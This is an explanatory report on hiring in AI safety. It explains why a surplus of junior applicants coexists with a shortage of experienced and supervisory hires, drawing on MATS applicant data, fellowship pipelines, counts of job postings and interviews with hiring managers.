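# Junior applicants and experienced hires in AI safety

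## What is the gap between AI safety applicants and AI safety jobs?

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Companies, nonprofits, universities and governments employ people to do it. For years their hiring managers have said that they can't find enough of the staff they need, yet they reject most applicants. Someone who has read that the field is short of talent and is then rejected repeatedly may reasonably wonder whether the shortage is real.

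AI safety can have a surplus of applicants and a shortage of hires at the same time, because vacancies and applicants differ in seniority. A junior is a student, a recent graduate, an early PhD student, or anyone else with less than about three years of full-time research or engineering work. An experienced hire has several years of such work and can run projects with little supervision. "Senior" covers only experienced people who can also supervise others. A surplus of juniors does not relieve a shortage of seniors, at least in the short run.

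In an invented example, organisations advertise ten vacancies in one season, eight for people who can supervise and two for juniors. 300 people apply, of whom 280 are juniors and 20 have more experience, but only five of those 20 can supervise. The organisations hire those five and two juniors, which leaves three supervisory posts unfilled and 293 applicants rejected. Employers are short of supervisors while each junior has on average a 1 in 140 chance of a job, and the overall figure of 30 applicants per vacancy shows neither problem. If another 100 juniors had applied, their chance would have fallen to 1 in 190 and the same three posts would have stayed unfilled. Since somebody has to supervise new juniors, the unfilled posts may also be keeping organisations from advertising more junior ones.

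Seniority aside, a shortage doesn't make jobs easy to get. *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018), an article from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that had promoted the phrase three years earlier, explains that fields lack particular skills rather than talent in general, and that the narrower the profile, the harder it is to find anyone who fits. The article adds that a typical application process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so an organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would accept 3–30% and still turn most people away.

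Part of the confusion comes from the term "talent constrained". 80,000 Hours sometimes used one definition under which an organisation is talent constrained when a person who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by "earning to give", which means working elsewhere and donating. This definition concerns the value of one more suitable hire. An organisation with a single vacancy can meet it, so a talent constraint implies very little about how many jobs exist.

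### The usual route in

Most newcomers begin with a university group or an online course. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* cites Harvard's AI Safety Student Team as an example of a group that can sharply increase the number of students entering the field. Courses such as AI Safety Fundamentals take participants through set readings and discussions. Some people then get technical training at ARENA, a machine-learning bootcamp, or do a first supervised project through SPAR, a part-time remote programme.

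The next step is a research fellowship, a paid programme, usually about three months long, in which a newcomer does a project under an established researcher, the mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what organisations and individuals have published about hiring in the field, treats fellowships as the default way in for researchers. MATS, a large fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Cohort 10.0 ran in summer 2026.

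The fellowships are themselves hard to enter. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024), written for MATS, explains that the skills take years to build and the programme's research phase lasted ten weeks, so MATS found it more reliable to pick applicants who already had most of the skills than to train even a very fast learner. A fellowship therefore selects people as much as it trains them, and a junior who gets through one has already beaten a large pool of other juniors before applying for any job.

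After a fellowship, people look for a job, start a PhD, live on a grant as an independent researcher, or do another fellowship. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 profiles of current fellows and alumni from nine programmes and found that 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did one afterwards. Among people from ERA, 20.2% went on to a further fellowship, compared with 6.9% of those from MATS, which suggests that ERA works partly as a feeder. MATS had its strongest links with SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA. The data come from LinkedIn, where people often leave out less prestigious programmes, so the true share who had attended an earlier programme is probably higher.

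The older academic route is slower, running through an undergraduate degree, a machine-learning master's and then a PhD. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, a group that advised newcomers, described it in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a set of conversations that Chris Leong held in the GPT-3 era. Hepburn worried that the route works like a tournament. Someone who comes 53rd for 50 places is barely worse than the person in 50th, but misses the credential that the next selector will look for, and so starts the next round further behind.

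Experienced people can skip much of this. For instance, a software engineer who already works at an AI company may move to safety work without going through fellowship selection.

### Who does the hiring

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and each has staff working on safety. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and MATS distinguishes two tracks of safety work at these labs. Research staff explore and test new ideas, and implementation staff build those ideas into production systems, where a change that reduces harmful outputs mustn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't practise the implementation work, and the labs mostly fill those posts with their own engineers. A lab may therefore be hiring actively for safety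 but have few jobs for someone who has just finished a fellowship.

Nonprofit research organisations are much smaller, and yams and colleagues divide them at ten full-time staff. Below that size, an organisation usually exists to pursue one founder's research idea, money is tight, and the founders handle management themselves. Between about ten and thirty staff, the founders can no longer do all the management, and the organisation starts to need people who manage other people and projects. Growth can therefore change the kind of vacancy as well as the number.

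Academic groups are partly separate from the rest of the AI safety field. Their researchers treat the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, as one approach among several, and they value work that connects it to earlier AI research. Academic groups can also take on juniors as PhD students, while most nonprofits have no equivalent position.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute employ both technical and policy staff. Zurek notes that some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and others a policy or law degree. These requirements have little to do with ability, so the pool of eligible applicants can be small even when many capable people want the job.

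### What "experience" means

Employers in all these places ask for experience, but that can mean at least three things, and a person can have one without the others.

Years of work are the easiest to count. They show up on a CV, and an advertisement can set a minimum.

The ability to work unsupervised is harder to see. It depends a good deal on research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, scope them sensibly and drop bad ones without being told. Years of experience are weak evidence of it, since someone can spend them carrying out other people's plans. Organisations told MATS that even a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

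Familiarity with AI safety means knowing the field's arguments, its open problems and its people. It's hard to show on a job application. Hepburn's example was that nobody can write "I read Less Wrong a lot" on one, however much they learned from that forum. A long career in another field doesn't provide this familiarity either. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 13 people who averaged 15 years of professional work in technology, policy, law and other fields, and who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. A 21-year-old university-group organiser, by contrast, knows the field well but has almost no employment history. Zurek reports that organisations hiring for senior operations roles constantly face this trade-off, because most available candidates are either juniors who share their mission or seniors who don't.

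How much the familiarity matters depends on the type of work, for which MATS uses the terms iterator, connector and amplifier. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to shape the next. Connectors originate research directions by linking theory to experiment. According to the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS's Ryan Kidd, they often also found the organisations that pursue those directions. Amplifiers know enough to follow the technical work, but contribute mainly by managing or communicating, which helps other people get more done.

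According to yams and colleagues, organisations often hire amplifiers with little background in AI safety. Iterators from outside the field may need six months or more of study. Connectors are nearly impossible to recruit from outside, because the only good way to learn to reason about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it.

A junior's chances also depend on their archetype. Even an inexperienced iterator can be useful to a team with a backlog of experiments, while inexperienced connectors tend to contribute little for a long time. Yet in 2024, many applicants to MATS and similar programmes wanted to be connectors, and few organisations wanted to hire one. Some juniors were therefore both too early in their careers and aiming at the kind of research where experience matters most.

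### A complaint older than the current boom

These problems are not new. In Leong's interviews, Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, described a chicken-and-egg problem. There was plenty of money for research but too few places to do it, and new organisations were hard to set up without experienced staff. An anonymous interviewee said few people could both do alignment research and manage it, as a university's principal investigators do, and that these skills take time to develop. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a new organisation to house researchers because he thought no existing one could grow quickly. In the meantime, he took 14 people from the AI Safety Fundamentals course and gave each half an hour a week, then kept half of them and gave each an hour.

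Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as jobs. The lower figure covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, and the higher figure covers those who could do so within about half a year, given decent mentorship. He had recently founded Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and estimated partway through a hiring round that far more candidates met a reasonable bar than he could employ, enough to staff a handful of new organisations.

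Hobbhahn says that range is an intuition and admits that a founder is biased on the question. Still, it complicates the simple picture of a seniority mismatch, because by his account a good share of the rejected applicants were ready or nearly ready but lacked an employer. Most of the tenfold difference between his two figures consists of people who would need several months and someone to teach them, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how much training an employer is willing to do.

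His remedy was more organisations, but people able to lead them are already in short supply. He thought the field had partly caused this shortage itself, since research leadership can be learned and every senior person was once a junior. A later post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, instead blames incentives, arguing that status, pay and access to advisers tend to go to researchers, so people who might have founded organisations stay in research.

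It is still unclear how scarce founders are. Zurek looked for solid evidence that the field has too few of them and found only anecdotes and informal reasoning. There is better evidence for a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise, but much of it comes from MATS and Kidd, so posts that report the same shortage aren't always independent.

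## How junior are the applicants?

Most of the evidence on who applies comes from MATS, so it describes people applying for fellowships rather than jobs. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications and the applicants' education for five cohorts.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Sum of the four levels |
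|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

Most applicants to cohort 9.0 were above bachelor's level, with 36% at master's level and 28% at doctoral level. The other 35% were at bachelor's level. The pool had become more educated since cohort 6.0, as doctoral-level applicants rose from about 240 to about 360 and bachelor's-level applicants fell from about 520 to about 450.

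The totals go up and down because MATS alternated summer and winter cohorts, and the summer ones attracted more people, perhaps because students are free then. Summer applications went from 1,184 to 1,454 to 2,210. Winter applications grew faster. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports 429 applicants for that cohort, and the next two winter cohorts had 878 and 1,296. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that MATS applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, while the field was growing by about 25% a year.

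Some of the jump at 10.0 may reflect an easier form. *Applying to MATS* (2026) says that MATS has shortened the application and that most people finish it in one or two hours. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants to 10.0 had applied before, so adding the five totals would count many people more than once.

Most of these applicants want to do technical research. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 76% of the 10.0 pool chose the empirical track, which mostly means running experiments on AI models, and 31% chose theory. Only 20% chose policy and strategy. Applicants could pick several tracks, so the shares overlap.

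### Problems with the figures

The analysis of the applicant pool is unsigned. It is one of a series of 31, and the series overview, MATS (2026), gives 10 May 2026 as the date it was generated.

Its written takeaways contradict its table. They describe a growing bachelor's share and a modestly shrinking doctoral share, but between 6.0 and 9.0 the bachelor's share fell by nine points and the doctoral share rose by eight. They also describe 10.0 as roughly twice the size of 7.0, when it was 2.5 times as large. Another takeaway, that the share of applicants currently enrolled as students stayed within a fairly narrow band, may be true, but the other errors make it unwise to rely on.

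More seriously, the four education levels in the 10.0 row add up to only 75%, which leaves about 550 applicants unaccounted for. The analysis excludes anyone without a recorded education level, so missing answers may be the cause. Depending on these applicants' education levels, the true doctoral share could be from 8% to 33%.

The high end of that range is plausible. In cohort 10.0, the first with a centralised application review, the doctoral share dropped by 20 points and 25 points went missing. The new form or the software may have stopped recording some PhDs properly, which would produce a row much like this one. That is a guess, although the overview does mention a different software bug, fixed before the analysis ran, that would have emptied several columns without anyone noticing. For now, 9.0 is the latest cohort with usable education figures.

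### Education is not experience

Even a complete education table wouldn't show how long applicants have worked. An engineer with a bachelor's degree and 15 years in industry would be counted at bachelor's level, and so may a 19-year-old still in college. Someone two months into a PhD may be counted at doctoral level, along with a researcher who finished one a decade ago.

The MATS applicant table probably counts degrees in progress. Only 2% of applicants to cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 appear under "no college", yet Kidd said in January 2026 that 20% of MATS fellows had no bachelor's degree. The table most likely lists the undergraduates among them at bachelor's level.

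Rocket and colleagues used the same four levels for the 63 fellows of winter 2023-24, and explicitly included degrees in progress. They also gave the share of fellows who had finished a master's or a PhD, and the share who were still students (48%). The other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| Level | All fellows | Still studying for it | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 3% | – | – |
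| Bachelor's | 38% | 17% | 21% |
| Master's | 30% | 13% | 17% |
| Doctoral | 28% | 18% | 10% |

Nearly two-thirds of the fellows at doctoral level were therefore still working on their PhDs. If the same proportion held among applicants to 9.0, only about 10% of them had a PhD, rather than the 28% that the table appears to show. Fellows aren't a random sample of applicants, so this correction is rough.

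The split also limits what anyone can conclude about seniority. About 30% of the winter cohort were undergraduates or master's students, who are clearly junior. Another 10% had finished a PhD and had years of research experience. The remaining 60% could be junior or experienced. They were PhD students at unknown stages, a few people who had never been to college, and graduates who might have worked for six months or ten years.

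### The people MATS admits

The information about fellows is slightly better because Kidd also gave their ages. The median fellow is 27. The youngest is 18, since MATS can't take minors, and the oldest in the most recent cohort was between 55 and 60. About 15% have a PhD. His figure of 20% without a bachelor's degree matches the winter 2023-24 data, where undergraduates and people with no college education add up to 20%.

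The median fellow is 27, which is close to the boundary between a junior and an experienced hire. Someone who went straight from university into software at 22 would have five years of work experience by then. Someone who took a master's degree and started a PhD at 25 would have two years of full-time research. Half of fellows are 27 or younger, so many must be juniors, but the median fellow is well past being a fresh graduate.

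MATS's selection doesn't seem to change the educational mix much. In winter 2023-24, 28% of fellows were at doctoral level, compared with 20% of applicants to the next cohort, 6.0. With only 63 fellows, chance could account for the difference. The figures also come from different cohorts, so comparing applicants and fellows within one cohort would be much better evidence.

Rocket and colleagues asked the fellows what they would have done that winter if MATS hadn't existed. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes. So roughly a fifth of the cohort had, or expected to have, an ordinary technology job, but the survey figures don't show how long they had worked in one.

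Applicants who are new to machine learning may have years of experience in other fields. *Applying to MATS* describes earlier machine-learning experience as helpful but not required, and many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. MATS also lists senior researchers, technical leads and senior policymakers among its fellows' backgrounds, alongside undergraduates and early-career engineers. A 40-year-old might be one of the most experienced people in a cohort while running their first machine-learning experiment.

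Fellows' qualifications also change after they leave. In the survey of former fellows in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the highest degree was a PhD for 20% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a bachelor's for 40%. The share with PhDs was twice that of the winter 2023-24 intake. Some of the difference may come from people finishing degrees they had already started, and some from which fellows answered the survey.

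Rocket and colleagues at MATS praised the academic and engineering talent coming into the field, and wrote that they remained committed to increasing outreach to experienced researchers and engineers.

### Other fellowships, and jobs

Other fellowships can be compared only through headcounts and examples. Anthropic has had more than 200 people through its Fellows programme since early 2025 and describes it as being for engineers and researchers. *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, about the Pivotal research fellowship, mentions an 18-year-old computer science undergraduate, a physics PhD and a software engineer with 20 years of experience. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* includes people who had already worked as software engineers or in careers outside technology. These examples show that experienced people get in but not how common they are, and programmes have good reason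 to stress their variety when advertising themselves.

Applicant pools probably differ because the programmes ask for different things. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes in a grid by how prepared an applicant should be. MATS, the Anthropic Fellows programme and Astra (run by the research centre Constellation) are in the top group. SPAR, ERA and Pivotal are one group lower, for people with some background who are ready for a real project. This suggests that the lower group attracts more junior applicants, but the author compiled the grid with an AI model's help and calls it "somewhat vibes based". A commenter also thought it absurd to put SPAR in the same box as ERA.

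The same post gives indirect evidence that a single applicant pool can vary widely. ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, has seven versions of its rejection letter. These include versions for people who are too young or at the wrong career stage, and for overqualified people, whom it encourages to apply as teachers instead. ML4Good probably sees both kinds of applicant fairly often, since it has written letters for them.

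There is much less evidence about applicants for actual jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites anecdotal reports that many generalist openings (in operations and fieldbuilding) attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. It doesn't break applicants down by age, education or years of work, and the anecdotes don't concern research posts.

Job applicants may well be older than fellowship applicants, because someone with a mortgage has more reason to apply for a permanent post than for a three-month programme. But fellows need jobs when they finish, so the two pools must share many people. The MATS figures are therefore a reasonable guide to who is trying to become an AI safety researcher, but not to who applies for any particular vacancy.

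### Why the pool skews young

Universities are an efficient place to recruit. Zurek argues that student groups reach large numbers of promising people and give their organisers experience before they have held a job in the field. The groups are also cheap to support. Kairos, which supports them, had only three employees until spring 2026. Several organisations, including Successif and High Impact Professionals, advise experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety, but Zurek found none that reaches them on a scale similar to that of the student groups. Young people are easier to find because thousands of them study the relevant subjects on the same few campuses, whereas engineers with ten years of experience are scattered across many employers.

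Moving into AI safety also costs a student less. In winter 2023-24 a MATS fellow received $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, plus housing and office space. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab earns around $350,000 a year, or about $29,000 a month. An engineer on that salary would give up five-sixths of it, while an undergraduate might give up a summer internship or nothing. Few engineers earn that much, so most would give up less.

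The loss of income may last longer than the fellowship. *Applying to MATS* reports that about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so a person who leaves a job for MATS may spend more than a year away from regular employment. Kidd said that MATS doesn't employ fellows, who receive grants from a third party. Not having an employer is a minor inconvenience for a 22-year-old without dependants, but it could rule out the fellowship for a parent who relies on an employer for health insurance.

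MATS used to pay more, offering $40 an hour in summer 2023. Its alumni then said they would have accepted the equivalent of $13.50 on average, and about 35% would have come for free. The lower rate allowed MATS to take about 18 more fellows in the winter. However, Rocket and colleagues point out that the survey could not reach people who stayed away because the stipend was too low. Those people are likely to be older and better paid, so the survey probably understates what it would cost to attract experienced applicants. One alumnus, who would have attended without a stipend, still valued it as a sign that the programme expected serious people and "not just fresh grads with nothing else to do".

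Finally, the field is young. If it grows by 25% a year, the estimate Kidd cited, it doubles in about three years, so even if nobody left, about half of the people in it would have less than three years of experience in AI safety. Many will have worked elsewhere first, but there can't be many who have spent a decade on the subject.

Kidd thinks youth can even be an advantage, because the newest AI tools haven't existed for long and younger people have often used them constantly. He still saw greater demand for people with more experience, and said working in a strong team teaches things people can't learn elsewhere.

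### How many fellows finish each year

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026. The post doesn't explain how Zurek arrived at this figure, which matters a great deal for the job market. Zurek's best guess is that governance fellowships would add some hundreds more, if that figure doesn't already include them.

The biggest programmes account for only a small part of the total. MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort, so even three cohorts in a year would come to about 360. Anthropic's 200 or so fellows are spread over more than a year. The estimate of 2,000 must therefore include many other programmes, and probably part-time ones such as SPAR.

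It also counts completed fellowships, and some people do several. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 21.5% of fellows had done another fellowship before or after the one Clay recorded. Anyone who finishes two in 2026 would count twice, so the number of new job-seekers must be lower than the number of completions. It is hard to tell how much lower, because Clay's figure covers whole careers rather than a single year.

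Still, the number is large for such a small field. In the winter 2023-24 retrospective, Rocket and colleagues put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500. Growth of 25% a year would bring that to fewer than 900 by mid-2026. No reliable recent headcount exists to check this rough projection, and Zurek lists one among the figures the field most needs. But even if the number of people finishing fellowships in 2026 were only half of Zurek's lower figure, it would be about 1,000, more than the entire projected technical research workforce.

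## How much experience do employers ask for, and of what kind?

People who finish fellowships in 2026 will find very few jobs advertised for juniors. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. Only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

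There were about four early-career roles and 32 senior ones. Most of the other 33 had titles that don't indicate a level, such as "Research Engineer". AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) explains that the project leaves such titles unclassified. A role counts as open to early-career applicants only if its title contains a word like "intern" or "junior", or if the employer asks for two years of experience or less. The 6% early-career share is therefore close to a minimum. If every unclassified role were open to juniors, the share would be about 54%. That is surely too high, but the data don't show where in this range the real share lies.

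The senior share is uncertain too. A title counts as senior if it contains a word such as "director", "manager", "lead", "chief" or "founding". But a chief of staff at a ten-person nonprofit may have less experience than a research engineer with none of these words in their title, and an office manager may need hardly any. "Staff" is also on the list, presumably because technology companies use "staff engineer" for a senior grade. As a result, *Member of Technical Staff, Research* at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, may be counted as senior even though the advertisement is for researchers at more than one level.

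### Which jobs the count leaves out

Three organisations account for 74% of the 69 roles in the sample, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had 24 roles, the Center for AI Safety had 15 and Apollo Research had 12. A single hiring round at Goodfire could therefore shift the headline figures. Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research don't publish their openings in a format that the project's software can read, and nobody had yet added them by hand.

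Google DeepMind and OpenAI are missing. The AIS Hiring Snapshot reports a nearly identical share of early-career roles at Anthropic and suggests that the pattern holds across the field. But most jobs on Anthropic's board aren't safety work, so the match is weak evidence about safety hiring there.

Each advertisement is also counted as one job, although METR has merged its research openings into a single advertisement for individual researchers on two teams and a leader for a third. METR's three listings may also include a standing form for general expressions of interest, which was still in its job feed that month (METR, 2026). The form dates from January 2023 and isn't a vacancy.

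Many jobs never appear on a public board. According to the project, this is probably most common for senior jobs and those that employers fill through personal contacts, so getting in early may be even harder than its figures suggest. But the count also leaves out junior places. A single MATS cohort has about 120 fellows, compared with four early-career roles in the whole count. A fellowship is no substitute for a permanent job, but MATS Research describes fellowships as an important source of recruits, so an organisation may well hire a former fellow without advertising a junior post.

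The 46% senior share also combines research and operations roles. The project's own examples of senior titles include chiefs of staff and directors, so the senior share of research jobs alone could be higher or lower.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), an older count, found far fewer senior roles. It covers AI-related jobs on the nonprofit's board, which averaged 63 new postings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Most were for people with 1–4 or 5–9 years of experience, while entry-level and senior jobs were less common.

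Entry-level jobs are scarce in both counts. The counts differ on senior jobs, probably in large part because they measure different things. A manager's job that requires four years of experience is senior by title but falls into 80,000 Hours' band of 1–4 years. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list, and its figures are more than a year older. It calls the 1–4 band "junior", but this report counts someone with four years of full-time research as an experienced hire. The band therefore can't be used to work out how many of the jobs a recent graduate could get.

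### Advertisements for research and engineering jobs

The wording of individual advertisements is more informative than the totals. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (30 June 2026) advertises a job running machine-learning experiments to understand and steer powerful AI systems. Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of contributing to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research. Research papers are a plus but not required. Candidates need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and the years of experience required depend on the level of the job.

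An earlier copy of Anthropic's advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed the same requirements but a salary of $315,000 to $340,000. The range is now $350,000 to $500,000. A range this wide would make sense if Anthropic uses one advertisement to hire at several levels.

A good fellowship can provide research experience and familiarity with safety. Significant engineering experience is harder to get. A machine-learning PhD student who has spent two years building training systems might have it, but someone whose only technical work is a three-month project probably doesn't.

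METR doesn't give a number of years for its research role either. It wants people who know from experience how frontier machine-learning projects succeed and fail, and who can produce something useful from a confusing or badly posed question. They should also be able to lead large engineering projects from the first idea to delivery. METR accepts that candidates may not have every skill, and it judges them mainly through work tests. METR's *Careers* also lists interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, though not every candidate goes through every stage.

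Apollo Research is the most open to people with unusual backgrounds. When it was advertising for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* in October 2025, it required no formal background or industry experience and welcomed self-taught candidates. It did want experience of empirical research related to scheming, which is when an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. In a newer advertisement, *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, Apollo lists a range of skills and doesn't expect any one candidate to have them all.

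By contrast, in METR's job feed, its *Senior Software Engineer* posting and a job-board listing for Apollo Research, engineering and legal jobs have a minimum number of years of experience.

| Job | Type of work | Minimum years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment | Research | Depends on job level |
| METR, member of technical staff | Research | None stated |
| Apollo, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* | Research | No industry experience required |
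| METR, cloud infrastructure engineer | Engineering | 8 |
| METR, senior software engineer | Engineering | 7, or equivalent expertise |
| Apollo Research, backend engineer | Engineering | 4 |
| Apollo Research, legal and compliance manager | Legal | 4 after qualifying |

If other organisations do the same, most of the 11 roles used to calculate the median of four years are not research jobs, and the median isn't a good guide to what research jobs require. Seven advertisements from three employers are too few to establish this, especially since they were not all open at the same time.

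The difference plausibly comes from how established each kind of work is. Managing cloud servers is much the same job at METR as at a bank, so eight years at a bank are good evidence that someone can do it, and METR treats familiarity with AI safety as a bonus. Research on scheming is so new that hardly anyone could have eight years of experience in it, and an employer who required that much would get few applicants, if any.

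The research jobs are still not easy for juniors to get. People usually need years to gain significant engineering experience or learn to lead large projects, whether or not the employer specifies how many. Advertisements are also partly wish lists. Both METR and Anthropic encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement, so the people they hire may have less experience than the advertisements ask for. If competition is strong, they may have considerably more.

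### What hiring managers want

In winter and spring 2024, yams and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts for MATS. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 30 minutes to two hours.

Interviewees at frontier labs most wanted experienced iterators with a strong machine-learning background. Their teams had a long backlog of experiments and of questions not yet turned into experiments, and an experienced iterator could work through both without much direction. Small organisations wanted iterators with some experience, but not necessarily a lot. Several growing organisations that needed managers preferred to hire for soft skills. Their leaders already had a strong research vision, and the organisations had noticed that candidates with one tended to be worse at compromise.

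A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, objected in the comments that managers were the team's most important hire. The team had struggled to find people who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing and believed in its research agenda. One of the interviewers replied that this was compatible with the findings, since each new manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. A lab can therefore need a manager most urgently but need many more iterators. Rankings of what employers want are easy to misread because they rarely distinguish urgency from quantity.

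By late 2025, MATS Research was describing a stronger preference for hires who could work independently. In its 23 interviews, organisations said they had to hire people who needed minimal supervision, because their senior staff had little time to train anyone. These hires were typically experienced, senior researchers who could set a research agenda and contribute immediately. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field, calls the result a synthesis of impressions, and doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. It says some larger, well-established organisations were an exception, because they clearly had the capacity to grow but were held back by internal limits on headcount. MATS gives no separate results for small organisations, so they may have become stricter since 2024 or may still accept people with less experience.

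The MATS findings are also hard to reconcile. MATS found that the typical hire is expected to be able to set an agenda, but that technical teams most wanted iterators to carry out existing ones. In the comments, MATS partly resolved this by explaining that labs still want iterators but increasingly want ones with exceptional research taste, because they expect AI to take over much of the routine experimental work.

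Several of the skills that interviewees found lacking don't depend much on age. They wanted people who could find their way around a large codebase, tell when quick code is good enough and when it has to last, and coordinate with other teams. Someone with two years at a fast-growing software company may have had more practice at all of these than a professor. Interviewees considered research taste the most essential skill, and it was also the hardest to develop.

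BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar answers from hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, adds that a strong track record can be years of professional work or "a few impressive projects", so a talented 23-year-old could in principle have one.

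BlueDot's example profiles are much more demanding. The researcher profile describes a lead with recognised expertise, publications and a strong professional network. The engineer profile describes someone who makes good decisions about the design of complex systems and can help a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug. BlueDot warns that the profiles are illustrative composites. None describes a junior researcher, so they can't show what an organisation would accept from one.

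The most encouraging results for people with little experience come from 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, which covers 38 people who run organisations working to make advanced AI go well. Several of them said talented people, or those who had spent one to three years building relevant skills, could learn enough about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship to get a job. For policy roles, one to three years of general policy experience was also plenty.

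However, the statement about courses and fellowships explicitly excludes technical AI research, which is the work most MATS applicants want to do. 80,000 Hours also doesn't give a number for "several", so it could mean five people out of 38. The results appeared in a newsletter for job hunters, and its author presented it as good news that nobody needs ten years of experience to contribute.

The same leaders had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. None of these is a type of technical researcher, and citizenship doesn't depend on work experience. So at least some of the shortages leaders report have little to do with the number of junior researchers or how quickly they gain experience.

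All four sets of answers come from organisations that train or advise applicants, and none comes with transcripts. They still agree on the value of being able to work independently. Years of work are only a rough sign of that ability. For iterators, yams and colleagues suggest looking at output per year. If two postdocs have spent the same amount of time in academia, the one who has produced substantially more papers or code of the same quality is the better iterator.

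### Research and production work at frontier labs

Long experience matters most for implementation work at frontier labs. MATS Research found that this work requires senior software engineering skills. People usually develop these over years in industry. Labs mostly fill the posts with their own engineers, so an outsider may have to join as an ordinary engineer and move across later. Counts of job board advertisements leave out these internal moves.

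Research jobs at the labs are more accessible. According to MATS, labs will consider former fellows with either specific expertise, such as experience evaluating language models, or a strong commitment to the lab's mission.

But research at a frontier lab also involves a lot of engineering. In 2024, yams and colleagues reported that virtually all roles at these labs required very strong software development skills, because many developers would struggle in the labs' large codebases. The commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one of the team's papers, would have been impossible without research engineers solving very hard engineering problems. This may be why Anthropic lists significant engineering experience first among its requirements for alignment researchers.

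### Experienced people who don't get hired

80,000 Hours frequently hears from employers who would love to hire people with many years or even decades of professional experience. Some applicants with that background still can't get into the field, which suggests that employers want more than years of work.

The career changers interviewed had an average of 15 years of professional experience. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another had about 15 years of senior experience in digital products, but organisations couldn't think of a way to use it. For seven of the career changers, out of either 13 or 18 (the interviewers give both numbers), further effort no longer seemed sustainable.

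A field-builder who matches experienced operations staff with AI safety organisations looked at 27 searches for senior operations staff and found that only seven had succeeded over six months. Many of the searches had lasted at least four months and attracted hundreds of applicants. In the worst cases, an organisation with fewer than ten staff used the equivalent of one full-time employee's working hours on the search for several months. About half of the successful searches were closed rounds, so most outsiders couldn't have applied.

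The field-builder initially concluded that experienced operations people who knew and cared about AI safety were extremely rare, but changed their mind after speaking to about 100 people. Many of the experienced people in that group had taken several BlueDot courses and followed the field closely. Employers tended to reject them at the first stage without explanation, or at the last stage because they didn't seem to fit the organisation's culture.

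This evidence is limited because people who seek out a matchmaker are likely to be unusually committed. About 35% of those the field-builder met were students or had less than three years of experience, and the judgement that the others were strong candidates rests mainly on conversations. Few of the field-builder's roughly 60 referrals had yet led to offers, although the earliest were only two weeks old.

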